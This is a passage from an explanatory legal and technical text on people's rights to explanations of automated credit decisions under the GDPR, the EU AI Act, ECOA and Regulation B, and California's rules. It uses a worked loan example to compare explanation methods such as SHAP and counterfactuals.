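How much Ana could learn about the lender's model would depend partly on her legal rights. In the European Union, Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The main authority on what those words require is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided on 27 February 2025 in a case about a phone contract for €10 a month.

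### The refused phone contract

A mobile phone operator refused a contract to a woman, identified in the judgment as CK, because an automated assessment had found her not creditworthy. The assessment came from a credit-rating company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK turned to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic involved. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret meant it did not have to tell her anything more.

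In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the company had infringed the GDPR. The company had given CK a score and said it had weighted certain social and demographic facts about her equally, which was not enough for her to understand how it had reached the score. The ruling became final, but Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had already met its obligations. CK challenged the council's decision in Vienna's Administrative Court, which then had to decide what information the company had to give her.

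That court had reason to think the company's account was false. The information CK had received suggested that her credit standing was very good, while the profile behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The court appointed an expert, who concluded that CK needed the personal data the company had used, its mathematical formula, the value it had assigned her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value.

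The expert also wanted CK to see how the same formula had scored other people. The loan model shows why. Suppose the lender falsely told Ana that it gives income and savings 20 points each. That formula would also give her 40, so she couldn't detect the error from her own score. But an applicant with a high income and no savings would score 40 under the false formula and 60 under the real one, so seeing that applicant's actual score would expose the error.

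The Vienna court referred its questions to the CJEU in 2022. Before answering them, the CJEU held in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. That ruling matters to people like CK, who need an explanation from the agency that scored them even though another company turned them down.

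### What the company has to explain

The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation. Legal scholars had disagreed about this for years. In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation of automated decisions. Wachter and Mittelstadt also proposed counterfactual explanations that year.

According to the judgment, the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to a person's data to reach a particular result, such as a credit profile. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and it must let the person understand which of their data the company used. Its main purpose is to help them express their view of the decision and contest it. A complicated model doesn't exempt the company from this duty.

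The CJEU held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It therefore did not adopt the expert's list as the standard.

A lender can still disclose a simple formula. Ana's lender could tell her, "Everyone starts with 20 points. We add 40 for a high income and 20 for savings, and approve anyone who reaches 60. You have savings but a low income." That would probably meet the requirements, but even a complete list of a neural network's weights would not.

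The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful. Blaming Ana's refusal on her district would not meet that requirement, however well it fits the lender's past decisions. The judgment also requires Dun & Bradstreet to explain why CK's real profile differed from the result it had given her. That means explaining why it rated her as not creditworthy rather than highly creditworthy. In Miller's terms, this is a contrastive question, and the foil, "highly creditworthy", comes from the company itself.

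Before the CJEU rules on a case, an Advocate General may give a non-binding opinion. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, Richard de la Tour (2024) agreed that people are not entitled to the algorithm, but he would have required more of the explanation than the judgment expressly does. He thought the explanation should describe the method, the criteria and their weighting, and allow the person to verify a "causal link" between the result and both the method and the criteria.

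The CJEU did not repeat either requirement. A duty to state the weighting would have pushed companies towards numerical explanations, such as the points in the loan formula or a feature attribution. Under the judgment, a company may be able to comply by describing in words which data it used and how. Richard de la Tour wanted people to be able to check the causal link between the stated criteria and the model's score, not whether those criteria cause anyone to repay a debt.

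### Stating how varied data would change the result

For profiling like CK's, the CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. A counterfactual search answers this kind of question. The CJEU offered this as a possibility for the national court to consider, so companies are not obliged to use counterfactuals and cannot assume that a counterfactual will always be enough.

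The word "result" could mean the score or the decision. If it means the score, the lender should tell Ana how changes to her income and savings would affect it. If it means the decision, the lender only has to mention her income. The judgment's example of a result is a credit profile, which suggests the score. A refused borrower would usually want to know about the decision too.

A single counterfactual might also omit some of the data the lender used, which the judgment requires it to disclose. "We would have approved you with a high income" is true, but Ana can't learn from it that the lender also used her savings. The lender could fix this by reporting what happens when it varies each entry the model uses, including entries that never change the decision.

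All of this concerns the model, so the lender would give Ana the same answer in the jobs world and the rent world, whether or not moving would help her. The lender could follow the CJEU's suggestion by naming an income she has no realistic way of earning, and it would not have to promise that the same income would still be enough after it retrains the model.

### Trade secrets and checking the explanation

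A company cannot refuse an explanation simply by calling its formula a trade secret. If it thinks the information CK is entitled to contains trade secrets or other people's personal data, it has to give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much she may see. Secrecy can limit her access but should not remove it entirely. The CJEU held that the interests must be weighed case by case, so it ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

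Richard de la Tour expected such conflicts to be uncommon, because the right does not normally cover the algorithm. When they arise, the procedure may make up for some of what the person cannot check. An authority that receives the loan formula can apply it to a few invented applicants and quickly see whether income and savings carry equal weight. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg showed how hard this check is for outsiders who have only decisions and explanations. But an authority or court has to become involved first, and most people who receive a plausible explanation will probably never ask for that.

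### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act imposes further duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including those used for purposes listed in its Annex III, such as credit scoring. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, from the deployer, which uses it. A lender that builds its own model can be both.

Article 86 of the AI Act is the provision closest to the GDPR right. Anyone on whom a decision has legal or similarly significant effects can obtain an explanation from the deployer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) quotes the article as requiring "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

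The GDPR right described above concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 covers decisions based on a high-risk system's output, so it appears to apply even when an employee makes the final decision. If a loan officer read Ana's score and then refused her the loan, Article 86 would be the more obvious provision to rely on, although the SCHUFA ruling might still bring the score itself under the GDPR.

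No explanation method can supply everything Article 86 requires. SHAP or a counterfactual might help identify the main elements of a decision, but the system's role in the procedure depends on how the lender uses the score. Ana would need to know, for example, whether a score below 60 leads to an automatic refusal or a loan officer can override it.

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) describe the Act's other explanation duties in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*. Article 11 and Annex IV require providers to prepare technical documentation of a system's design, logic, parameters and performance. Articles 13 and 14 cover instructions for use and human oversight, including the system's limitations and how to interpret its outputs. The table classifies these duties and the GDPR right by the questions they raise about a model.

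| Provision | Scope | Main questions |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | One decision and the logic behind it | Which inputs moved this score? What different input would have changed the decision? |
| AI Act, Article 86 | One decision, afterwards | Which inputs moved this score? |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Single outputs and the whole system | Which inputs moved this score? How does the model behave overall? |
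| AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | The whole system, beforehand | How does the model behave overall? |

The lender needs both kinds of explanation to comply with Articles 13 and 14, which serve the people who operate and oversee the system. A loan officer should know that savings alone can never get an applicant approved, which is a fact about the whole model. To review Ana's case, the officer also needs to know which of her entries lowered her score. For the documentation under Article 11, the lender could draw partial dependence plots before anyone applied, but it could not calculate Ana's SHAP values until it had her application.

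None of these provisions requires the lender to predict what would happen if Ana moved to district 1 or to establish what causes borrowers to default.

### When the AI Act's duties apply

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed most of them because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the EU published the Omnibus on 24 July, and it came into force six days before the original start date.

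| Provision | Date for Annex III systems such as credit scoring |
|---|---|
| Articles 11, 13 and 14, and the documentation in Annex IV | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 86 | Formally 2 August 2026, but probably without effect until 2 December 2027 |

The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 11, 13 and 14. These sections will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI systems that are high-risk because they form part of regulated products. Article 86 is outside Chapter III, and the Omnibus neither amends it nor gives it a new date, so it applies from the Act's general starting date, 2 August 2026.

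It is doubtful whether Article 86 gives anyone a usable right yet. It applies to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, but the Omnibus postponed Article 6(2), which classifies those systems as high-risk. One could reply that the list already exists, and that the legislators would have delayed Article 86 too if they had wanted to.

The amended Article 111(2) is a stronger obstacle to applying Article 86 today. For high-risk systems already on the market or in service before "the date of application of Chapter III", the Act applies to operators only if the systems undergo significant design changes from that date onwards. Any credit-scoring model in use today entered service before 2 December 2027, and any change made today also comes before that date. Read literally, this means that lenders have no duty under Article 86 until then. The text doesn't say so directly, and its wording is imprecise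 because different parts of Chapter III apply from different dates, so a court might read it differently.

Under Article 111(2), a private lender with a model already in service by December 2027 can keep it outside these duties long after that date, as long as its design does not change significantly. The recital explaining the rule does not mention retraining, so a lender that updates its model every year with new data may not know whether it still qualifies. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. That deadline would have applied to Amsterdam's welfare model, Smart Check, if the city had kept using it.

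The Omnibus also lets more companies use the simplified form of technical documentation under Article 11. Small companies already had this option, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that it now extends to firms with fewer than 750 employees and annual turnover of no more than €150 million.

For now, a refused borrower has to rely mainly on the GDPR. The Omnibus on AI did not amend the GDPR, but a separate proposal would. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) accompanied both proposals in November 2025. The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment interprets the GDPR's current wording, so changes to Article 15 or to Article 22's rules on automated decisions could alter what people in CK's position can demand.

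### Ranking ten methods against the AI Act

None of these provisions names an explanation method, so companies have to choose one themselves. Sovrano and colleagues tried to help by ranking ten methods that work on any model. They began with 30 surveys that covered more than 100 methods, and kept those that at least ten of the surveys cited. The ranking then took four steps:

1. They rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties. For example, a method does well on "no false positives" if it names only features that influence the output, and on "no false negatives" if it omits only features that don't.
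2. A legal expert among them worked out which properties each provision requires. For Article 86, these are the absence of false positives and false negatives, stability, sparsity and, in part, resistance to manipulation.
3. They excluded methods with the wrong scope or stage. A method for Article 86 has to work on a single decision after the fact, while one for Article 11 has to describe the whole model beforehand.
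4. They combined the ratings into a score between 0 and 1.

To combine the ratings, they grouped the required properties into faithfulness, robustness and complexity. A method's result in each group is

sum of (legal weight × rating ÷ 5) ÷ sum of legal weights

where the weight is 1 for a mandatory property, 0.75 for a preferable one and 0.5 for a partial requirement. The overall score is the average of the group results. For Article 86, SHAP gets 1 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for sparsity, so its overall score is 0.80.

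| Provision | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 86 | SHAP (0.80) | Anchors (0.68) | RuleSHAP (0.67) |
| Articles 13 and 14 | SHAP (0.84) | RuleSHAP (0.70) | Partial dependence (0.65) |
| Article 11 and Annex IV | SHAP (0.76) | RuleSHAP (0.73) | Partial dependence (0.70) |

RuleSHAP is a method that uses SHAP values to help it extract readable rules from a model.

The filter for scope and stage is the most useful part of this work, because it depends much less on anyone's opinion of a method's quality than the scores do, and a company could use it without accepting any of them. It rules out partial dependence plots for Article 86, since they average over the whole population. It also rules out LIME, anchors, DiCE and CEM (a method that looks for the smallest sets of features whose presence or absence accounts for a decision) for Article 11, since all four need a particular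 case to explain.

The scores are less well supported. ChatGPT produced the first estimates, which the three researchers then reviewed against published studies. They changed every estimate, so the final ratings are their own, but these are still expert judgements, not measurements. Sovrano and colleagues say that the ratings only have meaning relative to the other methods in the set, and that a high score does not prove legal compliance. They also suggest that the final score can be read as a percentage of alignment with the law, which is hard to reconcile with how they calculate it. A rating of 1 means that a method lacks a property entirely, yet it still contributes 0.2, so a method with none of the required properties would be 20% aligned.

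The ranking stayed the same when the researchers changed the legal weights by up to 0.2. They did not vary the ratings, which affect the ranking more. By their formula, DiCE and CEM also score 0.67 for Article 86, so they tie with RuleSHAP for third place. Raising DiCE's stability rating from 1 to 2 would lift its score to 0.71 and put it ahead of anchors. SHAP's lead is larger, but it depends on top ratings for avoiding false positives and false negatives. If both were 3 instead of 5, SHAP would score 0.67 and fall just behind anchors.

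SHAP has faults that give good reason to question those two ratings. Its conditional version gives a share to Ana's district, which is a false positive. SHAP can also give 0 to a feature that strongly affects the score, which looks like a false negative. Sovrano and colleagues warn that approximations can make SHAP less faithful, but both faults occur even when the values are exact.

The ranking also compares methods that answer different questions. For example, Ana's SHAP values are the same at the original lender and at the second lender, which would refuse her even with a high income. A counterfactual search or a statement of the kind the CJEU suggested could reveal this difference, but the highest-ranked method could not. A lender that wants to follow the CJEU's suggestion should therefore look for a method that varies the data, whatever its rank.

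### Whether the best method is good enough

A ranking always puts some method first, even if none is adequate. Günther and colleagues proved that many local explanations reveal nothing about a complex model beyond what the recipient already knew. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), they find it hard to imagine that local post hoc explanations in their current form could be appropriate for auditing, regulation or high-risk uses, and they apply this to the AI Act in particular. They make an exception if the developer asserts that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable for similar inputs.

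This is consistent with the ranking, because SHAP could be the best of the ten methods even if Ana couldn't reliably use it to predict what the model would do with a different application. The doubt is most serious for a regulator who hopes to learn how a model behaves by collecting explanations of single decisions.

This is less damaging to individuals' rights, because Ana doesn't need a description of the whole model to contest one decision. A correct counterfactual can point her to a wrongly recorded entry even if she doesn't know how the lender treats anyone else.

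Contesting a decision is harder when the company has something to gain from the explanation it chooses. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), written when the AI Act was still a draft, argued that post hoc explanations can help when everyone shares a goal, as when developers debug a model, but are unsuitable when the parties' interests conflict. It concluded that companies could not use black boxes for high-risk purposes if the final Act demanded a strong form of explainability. Article 86 requires only an explanation of the main elements of a decision, so it probably does not demand that strong form.

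The paper's concern about conflicting interests still applies, because several explanations of one decision can be correct. Suppose the lender approved anyone with 40 points. Ben could then get a loan with either a high income or some savings, and the lender might mention only the income because it would rather lend to people who earn more. A court could reject a false explanation because it does not describe the procedure "actually applied". Ben would find it harder to object to a true explanation that leaves out the easier option, especially if he doesn't know about that option.

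## Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

If Ana and Ben lived in the United States, they would have a right to know why the lender refused them. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a law against discrimination in lending, gives refused applicants this right, and Regulation B sets out how lenders must comply. The duty dates from the 1970s and covers decisions by loan officers as well as by models. The lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either give its reasons or tell the applicant that they have a right to them.

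### What the lender has to disclose

Regulation B requires the lender to give specific reasons and to identify the principal ones. According to the text reproduced on BankersOnline, a website for bank staff, the lender can't just refer to its internal standards or tell Ben that he failed to reach a qualifying score.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that issues Regulation B, gives more detail in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. This in effect requires faithfulness, so the lender could not give Ben's district as a reason for refusing him. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but thinks that more than four are unlikely to help anyone.

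The standard is otherwise low. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It could write only "income" in Ben's letter. He would guess that his income was too low, but for many other factors an applicant might not know whether a higher or lower value would help.

The lender also doesn't have to show that a factor makes sense. If a model gives points for the age of an applicant's car, the lender must disclose this even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The duty therefore concerns what causes the model's output, and it would apply even if a car's age had nothing to do with default.

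Sometimes the model accounts for only part of a refusal. Suppose the lender sent everyone who scored between 40 and 59 to a loan officer, and the officer refused Ana after reading her file. The lender's reasons for refusing Ana would have to come from both the scoring system and the officer's review, and no explanation method could recover the officer's reasons from the scoring formula.

### Two ways to choose Ben's reasons

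The CFPB accepts various methods of choosing the reasons for a refusal based on a credit scoring system, and describes two. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average, and select the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below it. One method uses the average among all applicants, and the other uses the average among those whose total score was at or slightly above the passing mark.

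At Ana and Ben's lender, an applicant who scores exactly 60 has a high income and no savings. The table shows what happens to Ben, who gets no points for income or savings.

| Factor | Ben's points | Average of all applicants | Ben's shortfall | Average of those who just passed | Ben's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Savings | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Compared with all applicants, Ben falls short on both income and savings, so the lender can give him both as reasons. Compared with applicants who just passed, he falls short only on income, so his letter would leave out savings. Either letter would comply with the commentary. But after the first, Ben might build up some savings and reapply, which would raise his score to 40 points, and he would be refused again. The second letter lists only income, the factor that kept him from getting the loan.

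The lender chooses the baseline here, as SHAP users also must. Ben can't know which comparison the lender used, because it doesn't have to tell him. The choice makes no difference to Ana, whose letter would name only income because she has more points for savings than the average in either group.

The comparison with all applicants can be more useful than the comparison with those who just passed. Suppose the lender approved anyone with 40 points. The applicants who just passed would then be people like Ana, with savings and a low income. Ben would be 20 points behind them on savings and level with them on income, so his letter would list only savings, although a high income would also have got him the loan. The comparison with all applicants would give him both reasons, and this time either one would be a way to get approved.

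The result can also depend on what counts as "slightly above" the passing mark. If the original lender included people with 80 points in the comparison group, the group's average for savings would rise from 0 to 10, and Ben's letter would list savings again.

Neither method tests a changed application, so neither can guarantee that improving a listed factor would change the decision. A counterfactual search does check this. The commentary doesn't prohibit a lender from including a counterfactual in its letter, but doesn't require one either.

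### Models that don't award points

Both methods assume that a model awards separate points for each factor, as the loan formula and all other additive models do. For such a model, the shortfall against all applicants is the independent version of the SHAP value with its sign reversed. The second method does the same calculation but uses the applicants who just passed as the baseline.

A neural network does not assign separate points to income, so a lender that uses one needs another way to measure what each factor contributed. Besides the two methods it describes, the CFPB accepts any method that produces substantially similar results. This test is hard to apply to a neural network because neither of those two methods produces a result to compare with the new method's.

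SHAP is an obvious candidate, but the lender would have to choose the version carefully. The conditional version gives Ben −10 each for income, savings and district. If the lender listed all three in his letter, one of the stated reasons would be a factor that its model never scored.

Even with the independent version, an accurate reason can be poor advice. The second lender's unusual formula gives Ana the same SHAP values, so it could accurately give "income" as its reason, but it would still refuse her if she found a well-paid job.

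### The withdrawn circulars

In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB (2022) confirmed that lenders must give applicants specific reasons for refusing credit even when they use complex algorithms. In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders may not rely on the checklist of reasons in its sample forms when none of those reasons accurately describes why they refused the applicant.

Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 documents that the agency withdrew together, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*. Acting director Russell Vought wrote that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final", but that the agency should not enforce or rely on the documents while it reviewed them.

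The duty that the withdrawn circulars interpreted remains in Regulation B and its commentary. A lender that picked the nearest item on a checklist would still break the rule that reasons must accurately describe the factors it scored. But lenders no longer have an explicit statement that a model's complexity is no excuse, and the agency that issued it has shown less interest in enforcement.

The CFPB has since amended Regulation B itself, through a final rule issued on 22 April 2026 and effective 21 July. The law firm Cooley lists three changes in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, concerning unintentional discrimination, statements that discourage people from applying, and credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. None of them alters the duty to give reasons.

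### How supervisors look at a whole model

Unlike Ben, bank supervisors are concerned with the whole model. They want banks to understand how it behaves and where it might fail, because a bank could lose a great deal of money if its model is wrong about thousands of borrowers. For 15 years the main American guidance on this was a Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other banking regulators, replaced it on 17 April 2026.

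The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, divides the checking of a model into three parts:

- *Conceptual soundness* concerns how the developers designed, built and tested the model, including their assumptions and choice of data.
- *Outcomes analysis* compares the model's outputs with what later happened, such as whether borrowers repaid.
- *Ongoing monitoring* checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change.

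The loan model shows why a bank needs the first part as well as the second. Outcomes analysis could not distinguish the lender's formula from the version that uses district in place of income, but anyone who examined the model's design would see the difference at once. Outcomes analysis also leaves out refused applicants like Ana and Ben, because the bank never finds out whether they would have repaid.

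When it isn't practical to check the theory behind a model's design, the regulators suggest that a bank could use "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". A partial dependence plot would be one interpretability measure. Because benchmarking is an alternative, a bank could apparently do much of the validation of an opaque model by comparing it with others, without explaining it.

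The guidance is also not binding. The regulators state that they won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, although they can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices. They expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers ordinary machine learning models but not generative AI or AI agents, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing. It also excludes simple arithmetic, and a formula as short as Ana's lender's might not be complex enough to count as a model.

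### The Financial Stability Institute on SHAP and LIME

Supervisors in other countries have the same difficulty with opaque models. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, compared six sets of guidance from five countries, including SR 11-7. Most of the guidance never mentioned explainability, but it required banks to document a model's logic and have independent staff check its soundness, which is hard to do if nobody can explain the model.

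They also noticed an awkward consequence of sorting models by risk. A model that nobody can explain gets a higher risk rating, which brings stricter requirements to understand it.

The paper assigns global explanations mainly to developers, validators and regulators, and local ones to customers. It lists five limits of techniques such as SHAP and LIME:

- They may not describe what the model really did.
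- Small changes to the input can produce very different explanations.
- An explanation may not hold for a wider population.
- No one has an accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete.
- A misleading explanation can look plausible.

The paper takes these points from earlier research and adds no tests of its own. The fourth is probably the most troublesome for a supervisor, who can set a maximum error rate for a model but has no comparable measure for its explanations.

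Two of the paper's examples show how easily explanations can go wrong. One, from an international body of insurance supervisors, uses SHAP to tell a customer that driving history had a 40% impact on her premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. This doesn't tell her whether her driving history raised or lowered the premium, or whom she is being compared with. The other describes LIME as giving risk factors a higher weight if changing them produces an output close to the original. LIME's weights apply to the altered copies of the input, not to the risk factors. This error in an otherwise careful paper supports the recommendation by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues that supervisors' staff get more training.

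They suggest that a bank might still need several such techniques, because its customers, managers and supervisors need different things. For an ordinary customer, they think a counterfactual may work better than a technical account. For example, the bank could tell an applicant that they would have got a mortgage if their average debt had been 15% lower.

At their strictest, supervisors could require banks to use readable models for critical decisions. They could also allow a complex model only if the bank shows how much better it performs than simpler ones in a variety of situations. The most permissive option is to accept a model that falls somewhat short of their standards for explanation, provided its performance is clearly and significantly better. The bank would then need safeguards, such as frequent tests of stability, human oversight and automatic "circuit breakers" that stop the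 model in extreme conditions. Where banks use a model to calculate how much capital they must hold, supervisors could limit it to certain kinds of loan or set a stricter minimum for the result.

The most permissive option makes sense only if the less readable model is meaningfully more accurate. For a lender's records, the difference may be small, since readable additive models did about as well as XGBoost on most of the tabular datasets that Nori and colleagues tested. Requiring the bank to compare its complex model with simpler ones could therefore settle many cases before anyone has to consider an exception.

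### California's right to the logic

California has a rule closer to the European right to an explanation. Its privacy regulations cover businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions about people. These decisions include granting or denying financial or lending services, according to Wilson's *Clarifying CCPA Requirements for the Use of Automated Decisionmaking Technology* (2025). Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

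A person who asks will then have a right to learn the business's specific purpose in using the technology, information about its logic, the outcome, and how the output affected the decision. The law firm Manatt lists these items in *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*. The explanation must be in plain language, as the National Law Review reported when the rules were close to final.

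People get the logic only if they ask for it. An earlier draft would have required businesses to describe it in the notice they give before using the technology, but the final rules dropped this requirement, according to the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins. That notice must still explain how the technology uses personal information to make a decision.

This would give Ana more than a letter with the word "income" in it, because the lender would have to tell her something about how its model works and what role her score played, for example that the lender automatically refuses applicants who score below 60. But she may not be able to use the right against a lender. California's privacy act exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on financial privacy, and that law covers much of what lenders hold about people who apply for personal loans.

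### Discrimination claims and causes in the world

The table classifies these American rules in the same way as the European ones.

| Rule | Scope | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B | One decision | Which inputs moved this score? |
| California's access right | One decision and the logic behind it | Which inputs moved this score? |
| Federal model risk guidance | The whole model | How does the model behave overall? |

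None of them requires the lender to establish a real-world cause. Outcomes analysis comes closest because it uses records of what borrowers did, but it tests only whether the model's predictions were right. A model can predict well from factors that don't cause the outcome, as the pneumonia model did with asthma.

Discrimination claims are more complicated. ECOA forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex and age. Suppose most people in district 0 belong to an ethnic minority and most people in district 1 do not. The lender refuses everyone in district 0, and every refusal letter correctly gives income as the reason.

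One kind of claim, called disparate treatment, is that the lender treated people differently because of their ethnicity. This causal claim is about the lender's conduct, not what makes borrowers repay. Changing an applicant's ethnicity would not change their score, since ethnicity is not an input. That doesn't fully clear the lender, because its managers might have chosen income as an input to keep out people from district 0. The formula would be the same either way, so evidence of their motive would have to come from elsewhere, such as their emails.

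The other kind of claim is disparate impact, which the NCLC, a consumer law organisation, describes as liability for practices that are neutral on their face but adversely affect people in a protected group. Such a claim starts with a count of approvals and refusals in each group, which no applicant can get from a refusal letter. The claimant must then show that the lender's practice produces the gap in approval rates. An analysis of the model can help here by showing that the 40 points for income account for the whole difference between the two districts.

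A lender has traditionally been able to defend such a practice by showing that it serves a legitimate business need that a less harmful practice couldn't serve as well. Ana's lender would need evidence from outside the model that people with low incomes repay less often, because the formula can't show this. The lender would not necessarily have to show that low income causes default, since a factor can help predict repayment without causing it. The court also wouldn't have to decide whether the town is the jobs world or the rent world, though a council that wanted to narrow the gap between the districts would need to know.

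It is now doubtful whether anyone can bring a disparate impact claim under ECOA. In its April 2026 amendments, the CFPB removed the provisions of Regulation B that supported such claims, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the act. If they do, applicants from district 0 who sued under ECOA would have to prove disparate treatment, and an accurate explanation of the lender's formula would do little to help them.
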